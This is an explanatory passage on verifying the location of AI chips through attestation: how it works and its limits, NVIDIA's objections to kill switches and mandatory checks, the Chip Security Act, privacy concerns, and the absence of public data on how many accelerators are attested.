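Attestation identifies the chip. Without a key that only the chip holds, a smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in the approved country to respond in the chip's place. Measuring the firmware also helps to show that nobody has altered the code that produces the response. But someone who extracted the key could still respond from the approved location, and a chip that its owner keeps offline cannot respond. A law would have to specify what happens when a chip doesn't respond.

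NVIDIA objects to mandatory controls in its chips. In an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in way to disable chips remotely would give hackers and hostile states a target. This is a strong objection to a kill switch but a weaker one to a location check, which needs only a signed answer. The Chip Security Act, as introduced, required location verification but not remote shutdown, though it also ordered a study of further security mechanisms. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest, because foreign buyers may avoid chips they think send information to the US government. Chinese regulators had summoned the company over alleged security risks in its H20 chip a few days before the post.

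NVIDIA has been more open to voluntary checks. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had built optional software that uses response times and its GPUs' confidential computing features to estimate a chip's location.

The privacy objection applies even without a kill switch. NVIDIA already collects data through attestation, and regular mandatory checks could add a record of where each company keeps its chips and when it moves them. Competitors, thieves and governments would all find that record useful. The checks would reveal less if they reported only whether a chip is in an approved region, or if someone other than the manufacturer ran the servers.

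### How many accelerators are attested?

No public figures show how many accelerators are attested or what share run in CC mode. Cloud providers publish which machines they offer but not how many customers turn it on, and a customer can rent a confidential GPU without checking its attestation report.

NVIDIA probably has the best information on who uses attestation, since its servers receive most requests for verdicts, expected measurements and revocation data. It would still miss some checks at sites that use cached data, and it couldn't tell from a request whether anyone had refused to run a workload because of the result.
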